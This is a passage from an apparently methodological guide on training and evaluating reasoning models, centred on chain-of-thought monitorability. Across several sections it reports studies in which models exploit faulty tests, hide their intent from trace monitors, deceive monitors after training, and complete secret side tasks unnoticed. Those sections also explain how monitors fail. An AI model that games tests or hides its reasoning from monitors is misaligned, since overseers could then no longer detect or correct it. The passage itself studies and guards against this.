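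Here π is the probability that the model gives a token, given everything before it, E is the average over attempts, and A is the advantage, or how much better an attempt did than others at the same prompt. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, calculate the advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from the attempt's own reward. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each failure has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

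A multiplies T as well as O even when the grader sees only the answer, so training makes every token of a successful trace more probable. This is how a model learns to reason better from a reward for correct answers, but it also reinforces anything else that tends to appear in traces before a well-rewarded answer.

Masking the trace removes T and leaves A × O. The model then learns to answer well given the traces it already writes. But the traces can still change, because the same weights produce the traces and the answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues masked the thinking tokens while training a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas. The model itself judged which arguments were better. Its thinking still shrank from 392 words to 265, while its answers grew from 780 to 1,078. In a run without the mask, thinking grew by 47% and answers by 17%.

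Removing the mask also extended the length penalty to the thinking tokens, so the two runs differed in their reward as well as their update. It reduced the relative weight on the answer too, much as in fine-tuning, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the unmasked run changed its style of argument less. A separate term that discouraged drift from the original model applied to every token in both runs, so even the masked thinking tokens received some training signal.

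The researchers trained each version only once, but they had a sensible rule for attributing an effect to masking: the unmasked run had to differ from the main run, and a third run, trained on synthetic dilemmas with the mask in place, had to match it. Both runs sided with whoever was telling the story more often than the main run did, the unmasked run by 3.7 percentage points and the synthetic run by 4.6. The researchers therefore did not credit masking with reducing sycophancy, since the main run may simply have turned out less sycophantic than usual.

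### Five training arms

A fuller experiment could reward a model for completing tasks and add a penalty for signs of misconduct, with the penalty applied in a different way in each arm. (An added reward on the trace works the same way with the sign reversed.)

| Arm | What the penalty depends on | What the penalty updates |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No penalty | Nothing |
| Trace penalty | The trace | Trace and answer |
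| Output penalty | The answer or action | Trace and answer |
| Output penalty, trace masked | The answer or action | Answer only |
| Separate models | The answer or action | Only the model that writes the answer |

The task reward updates the trace in every arm, since otherwise the model would get little direct training in how to reason. In the masked arm, the gradient is therefore:

∇J = E[A(task) × (T + O) + A(penalty) × O]

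With separate models, one copy writes the trace and a second reads it and answers. The penalty changes only the second copy's weights, so it can't affect the trace through shared weights.

Comparing the trace penalty with the output penalty measures the effect of letting the grader read the trace. Masking the trace tokens then shows how much of the output penalty's effect on the trace came through direct updates to those tokens. Any further change when separate models write the trace and the output suggests that the shared weights also played a role, although splitting the model might also affect performance.

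All the trained models should then take the same test with reasoning on and off. Suppose an experiment gave these invented misconduct rates:

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 40% | 30% |
| Trace penalty | 15% | 28% |

The penalty reduced misconduct by 25 points with reasoning on and by 2 points with it off. It evidently changed what the model does when it reasons and barely changed its direct answers. If both rates had fallen by 25 points, the model would have learned something that doesn't depend on a scratchpad. Training can cause leakage when thinking is off, so the experimenter has to recheck the reasoning-off condition for every trained model.

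The unit of replication in such an experiment is the training run. Ali and Hossain trained rationale and answer-only versions of one of their stronger models twice, with different random seeds. The rationale version scored 2.1 points below the answer-only version in the first pair of runs (p = 0.62) and 11.0 points below in the second (p = 0.0001). Both p-values come from comparing answers to individual test questions, so they indicate whether two particular trained models differ, but not whether the training method would produce that difference again.

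With only two pairs of runs, the average difference is −6.5 points, and the 95% interval based on variation between runs is about −63 to +50. Five pairs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about ±8 points around the average, but more test questions would barely help. Each pair should share a seed and training data order where possible, and the results should include every run as well as the average.

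### Measuring success, misconduct and detection

An experiment on trace penalties needs to measure at least four outcomes. **Task success** is the share of attempts that truly do what the user wanted, and the **misconduct rate** is the share that break the rules, for instance by exploiting a fault in the tests. A monitor's **sensitivity** is the share of misconduct it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of rule-abiding attempts it does not flag.

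Evaluators have to measure task success and misconduct using evidence from outside the trace, such as tests the model never saw. If they measured misconduct by the monitor's flags, a model that had learned to evade the monitor would look like one that had learned to behave.

A monitor's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the last two measures because it depends on how often the model misbehaves. If 10% of attempts involve misconduct, a monitor with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 95% = 89.5% of the time. If training raises misconduct to 80% of attempts, the same monitor is right only 51% of the time, even though the traces are no harder to read.

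Sensitivity itself is difficult to measure when the misconduct consists of following a planted cue. In these tests, the model answers with and without the cue, and the monitor has to detect the cue's influence from the trace. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that a model might have given the cued answer anyway. Let p₁ be the rate of cued answers with the cue, p₀ the rate without it, and S the share of cued answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. Then R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is the smallest share of those answers that the cue can have caused, and the monitor's detection rate on the answers it did cause lies between two bounds:

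(S + R − 1)/R ≤ detection rate ≤ S/R

Values outside the range 0 to 1 are set to the nearer limit. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts give the cued answer with the cue and 10 of 100 without it, so the cue caused at least 40 of the 50. The monitor flags 30. If all 30 are among those 40, it caught 75%. If the model would have given 10 of the flagged answers anyway, the monitor caught 20 of 40, or 50%.

A widely used measure reports only the upper bound. Fu and colleagues found that this can change whether a training method appears to help. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on logic questions with planted answers rose by 12.5 points using the upper bound but fell by 6.2 points using the lower one. This can happen if training makes the model less likely to follow the cue, which lowers R and widens the gap between the bounds.

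In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose an easier measure that needs no planted cue. A judge model rates each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). They score only correct answers to hard problems, so that confused reasoning on failed problems doesn't lower the ratings. Five models averaged between 95% and 100% of the maximum on both scales. With scores this high, the measure can detect a decline but almost no improvement. The researchers also warn that the ratings are no substitute for testing a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

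### What happened when developers penalized traces

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares agents trained on task reward alone with agents that also lost reward whenever a monitor flagged their reasoning traces. Both groups trained on coding tasks where they could earn the task reward by subverting the tests.

The penalized agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than the baseline agent. But the monitor missed almost all the remaining cheating because the agent had learned to hide its intent. Judged by the monitor's count alone, the penalty would have seemed to eliminate nearly all cheating. This result is somewhat specific to a monitor that reads only traces. OpenAI withheld the agent's actions from the monitor to study the trace penalty in isolation, and a monitor that also read the code changes would have had more evidence. OpenAI concluded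 that developers should not apply strong pressure directly to the traces of frontier models.

With only those two arms, the experiment can't show whether a penalty has to be based on the trace to have this effect. OpenAI proposed training against monitors that see only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks et al., 2026, ICLR) found that this can still produce traces that hide bad behavior from a monitor, and identified two mechanisms.

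A penalty applied only to a model's outputs may still change its reasoning traces in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking traces as well, since the same weights produce both. Second, a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking output more likely, so the attempts that avoid the penalty tend to contain such traces, and the policy gradient reinforces the trace along with the output.

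Drori and colleagues introduced two remedies and report a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with regular training. Masking the trace from the penalty's update stops the direct reinforcement, but the penalty can still affect the trace by generalizing through shared weights. Using separate models for the trace and the output removes that route too. The masked thinking in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model also changed, which is consistent with generalization through shared weights, but the evidence is weak because each arm had only one run.

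Traces can also become less informative without any penalty for misconduct. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first released in February 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained small Qwen models three times under each of four rewards. The tasks were programming, hard mathematics, and translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. The grading for each task had a deliberate fault. The programming reward used only two tests, both visible to the model, the mathematics grader accepted any negative number, and the Lean check accepted any statement that compiled, even a trivial one.

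The first reward covered only the task. The second added a bonus when a monitor reading the trace judged the solution genuine. The third also rewarded mutual information between the trace and the output. The fourth replaced the mutual information term with a reward for traces that led the monitor to the right verdict, which requires knowing whether the solution was genuine.

Mutual information here means how much better the model predicts an output from the trace that preceded it than from its other traces for the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average of 0.2 across all the traces for that prompt, the score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, before dividing by the output's length. An output that is equally likely after every trace scores zero.

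Under task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in mathematics and Lean. The monitor bonus made accuracy worse in all three tasks. In programming, the model exploited the fault less often at first, but after about 400 of 1,500 steps it began exploiting it again while deceiving the monitor. Adding the mutual-information reward kept the monitor's accuracy high in programming and mathematics, close to its accuracy under the reward that used the truth. The benefit was smaller in Lean, where the model still exploited the fault at a noticeable rate.

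The fall under task reward alone matters because no one was penalizing the traces, but accuracy overstates it. The models were also increasingly exploiting the faults, and a monitor with low sensitivity loses accuracy as misconduct becomes more common. Mutual information fell too, but it is close to zero for any model that gives nearly the same output every time, whatever its traces contain. The better evidence is that Anwar and colleagues read some responses and found traces that gave no sign of the exploit that followed. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would show how much of the decline came from such traces.

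The study also shows that ratings of a trace can diverge from its usefulness to a monitor. Adding the monitor bonus raised average coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 in programming and from 2.13 to 3.27 in mathematics, but the monitor's accuracy fell. Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every arm. A developer who tracked only coverage and legibility would have concluded that the bonus helped.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* further trains one of these models after it had learned to deceive the monitor. It applies the mutual-information reward only to the trace tokens, and the full method limits drift from the starting model only on the output tokens. This limit discourages the model from giving its traces a new private meaning.

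| Training after the starting point | Exploited the tests | Solved the task | Monitor's sensitivity | Monitor's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 97.1% |
| Mutual information | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 79.9% |
| Mutual information with a limit on drift | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 96.1% |

Mutual information alone looks best on misconduct and sensitivity. But in 1,000 attempts, the monitor would flag about 58 exploits and 179 innocent attempts, so only a quarter of its alarms would be real. With the limit on drift, it would flag about 99 exploits and 29 innocent attempts, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be real. However, it would miss around 167 exploits instead of 49. Without the limit, the model also failed most tasks outright, and its success rate varied so much over three runs that the standard error was 12 points. Its misconduct rate may be low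 partly because the model had become worse at programming in general.

### When the no-exposure arm has been exposed

These comparisons assume that the experimenter knows which graders could read the trace, but developers have sometimes been wrong about this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error let reward code read the model's traces in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases the trace reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The affected episodes involved graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

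Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, and it can't tell from its own evaluations. In a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of attempts with long traces, compared with roughly 0% for previous models. The error could explain the increase, but so could Mythos Preview's much greater capability. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't help much, because the same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Comparing the affected subjects with the others wouldn't help much either, since they differ in many ways and habits learned in one could spread to another. A clean test would require repeating the training with the error fixed.

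The starting checkpoint can also carry the effects of earlier training signals. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Giving every arm the same checkpoint makes the comparison fair, but the traces in the task-reward arm still don't show what a model would write without any pressure.

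*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two earlier cases in which Anthropic exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the training signal. The Opus 4.6 exposure affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes but came near the end of training. The Opus 4 exposure seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning traces.

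### Auditing the reward

Redwood Research proposes a direct test for exposure. The auditor takes a finished episode, changes only the trace, and runs the reward function on both versions. If the reward function is a fixed program, any difference in score shows that the reward depends on the trace. If it includes a model whose scores vary slightly between runs, the auditor scores both versions repeatedly and looks for a difference larger than the usual variation.

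The edits should include changes that would probably affect the score if the grader could read the trace, such as deleting the trace, doubling its length, or adding an open statement of intent to cheat. Swapping one harmless trace for another of equal length might not change the score even if the grader can read both. The auditor can also put a unique string in the trace and search for it in everything the grader receives. This detects exposure even when the score doesn't change.

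Inspecting a random sample of grader inputs is simpler, and how well it works depends on how common the fault is. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance that none of 100 random samples does is:

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

A reader who recognizes exposure on sight would almost certainly have found it. If the reader noticed only half the exposed cases, the chance of missing the fault would still be just 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. For a fault in 0.01% of episodes, the corresponding chance is:

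0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Finding that one with 95% probability would take about 30,000 samples. Sampling by environment is much more efficient if a fault affects every episode in the environments where it occurs, because one episode from each environment would then reveal it. Redwood Research also suggests checking especially influential parts of training, such as the end, more closely. Experimenters should run the audit before training begins, when a fault only needs to be corrected, and again on episodes from the actual run.

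If graders have seen reasoning traces during training, developers can use a similar comparison to estimate the damage. OpenAI discovered that this had happened during part of the training of several recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI compared scores from graders with and without access to the trace. The two groups agreed about as often as graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. A measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no change in the measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

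The review considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. Its main reservation is that the comparison could miss a penalty on rare content. If slightly different prompts already make graders disagree in 3% of cases, the comparison can't detect a 1% disagreement caused by the trace. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If 0.1% of those contained a remark about misaligned goals, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would have affected 0.0015% of episodes (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). An average over all scores would not show this, but over a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model not to make such remarks. An auditor could test for this by inserting such remarks into otherwise ordinary traces and measuring how much the scores for those traces fall.

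## Comparing reasoning-trained models with standard ones

Few evaluators can train several copies of one checkpoint, so most compare released models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. They attribute any difference in results to reasoning, even though released models usually differ in several other ways.

### What else can differ

| Confound | How it can create a difference | How it can hide one |
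|---|---|---|
| Base model | The reasoning-trained model has a better base and would have won anyway | A weaker base offsets a real gain |
| Size | The larger model knows more facts | A larger standard model does in one pass what a smaller one needs a trace for |
| Training data | One model learned from a stronger model's outputs | The standard model also trained on reasoning traces |
| Release date and contamination (test questions in the training data) | Only the newer model saw the test | Both saw it and score near the maximum |
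| Safety training | One model learned stricter rules about refusing | Extra refusals offset better judgment |
| Token budget | One model writes ten times as much | A low budget stops long traces early |
| Temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens) | One model makes more random slips | Temperature 0 sends a reasoning-trained model into loops |
| Prompt template | Only one model gets examples or an instruction to reason | A prompt written for standard models disrupts the other |
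| Truncation | The model with longer replies runs out of room and looks worse | Lost answers cancel a gain |
| Answer extraction | The scoring program fits one model's format | It misses correct answers from the better model |

Training data is hard to match even between models of the same size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, says that the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model does worse than comparable Qwen3 models on knowledge tasks. The Olmo developers think this is mainly because Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models on outputs from its largest one. Anyone comparing the two families could easily attribute the gap to a difference in reasoning training.

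Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, faced several of these confounds when they tested models on Korean technical and professional exams. To limit contamination, they took one of their two tests from the latest year's licensing exams and checked it against a large collection of web text. But they ran standard models at temperature 0 and reasoning-trained ones at 0.6. Some reasoning-trained models also did worse with Korean prompts, so the team also tested those models in English and reported the better score.

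Taking the better of two scores helps a model by chance alone, as does picking the best of several fillers, so every model should get the same choice of prompts. Temperature is harder to match because developers often recommend different settings for the two kinds of model. Running the standard model at both temperatures takes little compute and shows whether the choice affects the results.

### Which comparison answers which question

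| Comparison | What the difference estimates | Rank for measuring access | Rank for measuring training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hybrid model, thinking on and off | What a trace adds in a model that already has reasoning training | 1 | Can't measure it |
| Checkpoints along one training run | The effect of the training between them | 2, if each runs with and without a scratchpad | 1 |
| Sibling models from one base | The combined effect of two training recipes | 3, on the same condition | 2 |
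| Unrelated models | Which model does better | 4 | 3 |

Switching reasoning on and off in one model keeps the weights fixed, so the base model, size, training data and release date can't explain any difference. But both modes have had the same reasoning training, so the comparison can't measure that training's effect. If the training made the model blunter by the same amount in both modes, the comparison would show no difference. When Pradhan and Goley checked their findings with thinking on and off, they used four hybrid models and left out Olmo 3.1 because its Think and Instruct versions have separate weights.

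Switching off a model's reasoning often doesn't suppress it completely, so *Thinking Inertia* (2026) supplements the ordinary switch with increasingly strong methods of suppression. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models with reasoning on and off, but the models generate very different numbers of reasoning tokens, so an average over all five mixes the effect of having a trace with the effect of its length. Comparing results within each model avoids this problem.

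Turning on a model's thinking mode can raise or lower accuracy on the same task, depending on the prompt. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome. With no examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. The reported statistics imply that this drop came from 55 correct answers becoming wrong and 2 wrong answers becoming correct, and nearly all the new errors were real palindromes that the model rejected. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the easier tasks. Because the switch changes more than the reasoning trace, Larni and colleagues treat it as a choice available to users, not as a controlled test of reasoning.

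**Checkpoints from one run** are the best way to measure the effect of training when an experimenter can't do the training. The developers of Olmo 3 continued reinforcement learning on the same data to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Scores rose by at least 4 points on the AIME and by 20 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following. The larger gain was therefore in a skill that few people would call reasoning. Both models wrote traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either gain depends on them.

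*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from the base model through successive training stages. It also runs the three Think checkpoints with an empty thinking block, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training on the weights from the effect of the trace at test time.

**Sibling models** share a base but can differ in all their later training. The "standard" sibling may also have had reasoning training, a less obvious problem that the study of Olmo checkpoints describes. Olmo's Instruct model was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, starting from the Think model's first fine-tuned checkpoint instead of the base. Comparing Instruct with Think therefore can't show how a model behaves with no reasoning training.

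Comparing unrelated models can help a buyer choose a product, but it does little to show why one model does better, because almost any confound in the first table could explain the difference.

The design of the comparison can matter a lot. On the exams used by Hong and colleagues, turning on thinking raised the average scores of six hybrid models by 2.8 to 7.8 points, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.7 points higher than the related model V3. The larger gap may include an effect of training that can't be measured by turning thinking on and off, but the evidence is weak because the two comparisons use different models.

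### Splitting a gap between training and access

To measure both effects, an experimenter needs a standard model and a reasoning-trained model, each with and without a scratchpad. These scores are invented:

| | No scratchpad | Scratchpad | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 55 | 68, with prompted reasoning | +13 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 62 | 80 | +18 |
| Effect of training | +7 | +12 | Interaction: +5 |

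People often compare the standard model answering directly with the reasoning-trained model thinking at length, which here gives a gap of 80 − 55 = 25 points. There are two ways to split it:

- Change the training first, then add the scratchpad: (62 − 55) + (80 − 62) = 7 + 18
- Add the scratchpad first, then change the training: (68 − 55) + (80 − 68) = 13 + 12

The first split makes access look more than twice as important as training, and the second makes them look about equal. They differ because the scratchpad adds 5 more points for the reasoning-trained model than for the standard one (18 − 13), which is equivalent to training adding 5 more points when the model has a scratchpad (12 − 7). Those 5 points appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed entirely to either. The clearest report gives 7 points for training alone, 13 for access alone and 5 for the interaction.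 If a reader needs only two numbers, averaging the two splits gives 9.5 for training and 15.5 for access.

An error in one cell affects several of these numbers. If the reasoning-trained model leaked some reasoning into its answers, and a clean reasoning-off arm would have scored 58 instead of 62, the training effect without a scratchpad would be 3 points and the interaction would be 9. The two scratchpad cells may also differ greatly in length, so interpreting the 12-point difference between them requires an equal-compute control, such as several short attempts and a vote.

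If the reasoning-trained model's reasoning can't be turned off, the cell containing 62 can't be filled. An experimenter can still report the split of 13 and 12 but can't calculate the interaction. Leaving out the standard model's prompted reasoning is harder to justify, because filling that cell only requires a different prompt.

### A drop that disappeared when the weights stayed the same

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a simulated user sought emotional support. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on what the team calls warm restraint, which means listening without rushing to give advice.

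The team originally concluded from three comparisons of separate models that reasoning reduced restraint. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 below DeepSeek V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 below GLM-4-9B. They then switched thinking on and off in 11 models, using about 25 matched scenarios for each. With thinking on, restraint rose significantly in three models, by 0.33, 1.15 and 1.51 points, and fell significantly in none. The pooled change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57.

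Huang and colleagues were right to withdraw their earlier claim, because the switch is good evidence that traces don't generally reduce restraint in these models. It doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless, since the training could have lowered restraint equally in both modes.

The three original comparisons can't settle that question either. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 can both reason before answering, so two of the three supposedly standard models had reasoning training. Only the GLM pair appears to compare a reasoning-trained model with a standard one, and it has the largest drop. Running GLM-Z1-9B with an empty thinking block and GLM-4-9B with a prompt to reason would complete the comparison of both models with and without reasoning.

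Gaps of this size could be due to release date rather than reasoning training. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 points higher than GPT-5, and both are reasoning-trained. The prompt also affects the comparison. With the default support prompt, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1, a standard model. Adding an instruction to listen and not advise raised GPT-5 by 3.46 points and GPT-4.1 by only 0.75, which would put GPT-5 about 0.3 points ahead. The exact figure is uncertain, because GPT-5's improvement was only about half as large when scored by two other judges. Still, an evaluator who tested only the default prompt would have mistaken a default habit for a lasting difference in ability.

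### Auditing a comparison of everyday reasoning

Classical logic lets you infer "if it's raining, the moon is made of cheese" from "it isn't raining", which most people would reject. Conversely, most people would infer "you may have cake" from "you may have cake or fruit", but standard formal logic doesn't allow this. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 short inferences to test whether models follow formal logic or everyday reasoning. The two give different answers for 120 of them.

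They conclude that reasoning-trained models favour formal logic and that some standard models prompted to reason do better at everyday reasoning. They say the models in each of two pairs share a base, which should allow a controlled comparison. On the 120 items, most answers that were neither everyday nor formal were "undetermined".

| | Olmo 3.1 32B: everyday / formal | Qwen3 30B: everyday / formal |
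|---|---|---|
| Standard model, answering directly | 35% / 21% | 71% / 26% |
| Standard model, prompted to reason | 46% / 34% | 59% / 32% |
| Reasoning-trained model | 31% / 67% | 28% / 72% |
| Standard model, prompted to reason and told to use everyday judgment | 64% / 28% | 80% / 15% |
| Reasoning-trained model, told to use everyday judgment | 75% / 25% | 76% / 24% |

**Matched bases.** If the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models followed the same recipe as the smaller ones, the standard version had already trained on reasoning traces. Comparing it with the reasoning version then shows how two later stages of training differ, and could understate the effect of reasoning training.

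The group averages also include models with no partner: two gpt-oss models among the four reasoning-trained models, and Llama 3.3 70B among the three standard ones. The standard group leads with or without these models, but the size of its lead changes. On inferences that people accept but formal logic doesn't, it leads by 37 points overall but by only 14 in the two pairs. Llama, which scored 93%, accounts for much of the difference. On inferences that are formally valid but sound wrong, the lead is 37 points overall and 42 in the pairs.

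The experiment's description lists an 80-billion-parameter Qwen thinking model and a 30-billion-parameter standard one, but the results tables and sample answers give 30 billion for both. The larger number is probably an error. If it isn't, one Qwen model has almost three times as many total parameters as the other, and the two probably don't share a base model. Either way, each uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so computation per token would be similar.

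The standard models ran at temperature 0 and the reasoning-trained ones at their default settings, but temperature probably isn't the main reason their answers differ. On formally valid inferences that sound wrong, the Qwen thinking model gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time and its standard counterpart 66.7%, and neither score varied by more than a few points over three runs. Random sampling could produce such a gap only if it consistently shifted the answers in one direction.

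A more serious concern is that Ozeki and colleagues told the standard models to write their reasoning step by step but told the reasoning-trained models to reply with a single word. Giving both the same prompt would remove this confound. The experiment also didn't test the reasoning-trained models with reasoning turned off, so their preference for formal logic could come from their weights or from what they write in their traces.

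Prompted reasoning didn't affect the standard models consistently. It moved Qwen towards formal answers. In Olmo, it hardly changed the balance between the two kinds of answer, but both became more common because the model chose "undetermined" less often.

The last two rows of the table suggest a milder conclusion than the paper's. When told to use everyday judgment, the reasoning-trained Olmo gave more everyday answers than its standard counterpart, and the Qwen models were only 5 points apart. In these two pairs, most of the gap seems to come from how a model interprets the question of whether one statement follows from another. The gpt-oss models responded less to the instruction, reaching only about 50%. The everyday labels also come from a small group of annotators trained in logic, so they still need checking against ordinary people's judgments.

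### Theory of mind and a limit on length

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), Gong, Li and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of questions about this ability. HiToM has chains of beliefs about beliefs, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. This table gives the reasoning model's score minus the standard model's, or the score with thinking on minus the score with it off.

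| Comparison | Type | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Switch | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Switch | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | Siblings | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | Separate models | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | Separate models | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |

Reasoning-trained models did worse than standard ones in all five comparisons on ToMATO and better in all five on ToMBench. Results on HiToM were mixed. Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning breaks down on difficult social questions and that models match their answers to the options instead of working the answers out.

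Truncation could explain much of the HiToM result. The team limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at four characters per token, so many of these replies may have stopped at the limit before giving an answer. R1 did about as well as V3 on the simplest questions but got only 20% of the most complex ones right, against V3's 61%. Truncation would produce this pattern if harder questions lead to longer traces.

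Truncated replies could explain some of the reasoning models' low scores, and three further experiments don't rule this out. Stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and forcing an answer raised its HiToM score from 48% to 71%. The shorter trace may have helped it reason better, or forcing an answer may have produced one in replies that would otherwise have had none. o3 fell from 84% at its lowest effort to 69% at its highest, which could reflect worse reasoning or more truncated replies. Removing the answer options raised R1 from 55% to 69%, but it may also have shortened the traces, so that fewer were cut off. Counting the replies with no final answer, and rerunning them with a much higher token limit, would distinguish these explanations.

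The ToMATO result looks more robust. Qwen3-32B scored 73.2% with thinking off, 71.4% with thinking on and 72.8% with thinking cut off at 1,000 tokens. The cutoff removed most of the loss from thinking but gave no gain over leaving it off.

Gong and colleagues also prompted standard models to reason, which adds another cell of the two-by-two. They report that V3 improved from 66.5% to 72.3% on HiToM, a gain of 5.8 points. But V3 scored 69.4% without that prompt in their main results, which would make the gain 2.9 points. The two baselines also differ by 2.9 points, so the experiment needs a new baseline run alongside the prompted one.

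### Reasoning behaviors and the direction of training

Accuracy can't show whether reasoning training changes how models work through a problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of 15 small models on six tests. Reasoning-trained models scored higher than standard ones on four of the tests, but lower on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension (54.1% versus 58.4%).

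The settings also varied here, with temperatures from 0 to 0.7 for the text models and output limits from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. The comparison models included Qwen2.5, which is a generation older than the Qwen3 thinking models, and a base version of Nemotron. Older and less-trained models should do worse, so including them makes the standard group's win harder to dismiss.

Nyandwi and colleagues also excluded replies that their software couldn't parse. Judging from the counts, they dropped 118 of 8,400 replies from text models. Counting those as wrong would erase the standard group's lead only if at least 103 of them came from standard models on LogiQA2, which is unlikely. On that test, the standard models took more shortcuts, which often led to correct answers.

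A judge model also labelled behaviors in each reply. Thinking models corrected themselves in about 21% to 55% of replies, depending on the test, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. They also expressed uncertainty and tested alternatives more often. These gaps remained among text replies of similar length, except the shortest, so length explains only part of the difference.

Replies with more of these behaviors were not reliably better. Across the text models, replies that expressed uncertainty were 14 points less likely to be correct than those that didn't, while replies that tested alternatives were only 1 point more likely to be. Harder questions probably prompt more doubt, so the team also compared repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem. Expressing uncertainty then made no difference for a thinking model, but self-correction was associated with a 27-point higher success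 rate, so at least some of the extra deliberation was useful.

The strongest predictor of a correct answer was confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning. Of the text replies with this trait, 99.6% were correct, compared with 20.0% of those without it. But the judge saw the correct answer before labelling each reply, which could easily have made confidence look more justified when the answer was right. A judge without the answer key would give a fairer estimate.

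Nyandwi and colleagues compared two fine-tuned checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from an earlier point in training. The Think version corrected itself in 34.5% of replies and the Instruct version in 1.0%. Because the Instruct checkpoint was built from the Think one, the comparison shows that further training on answers without traces almost eliminated self-correction. Nyandwi and colleagues instead treat the two as branches from a shared base, which would suggest that training on traces created most of the behavior. Measuring how much reasoning training added would require running the same test on the checkpoint from just before that training.

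## Sampling, scoring and statistical tests

Each of these comparisons measures a difference between two arms, and part of that difference is due to chance. A different set of questions, or a second run on the same questions, would have produced a different result.

### Testing a paired difference

In the law-school test described earlier, turning thinking on changed six of 77 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues used to compare formats, uses only those six items because the other 71 can't show which arm is better. If thinking made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that six tosses all land on the same side, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With the twenty gains and fourteen losses imagined earlier, the p-value would be 39%.

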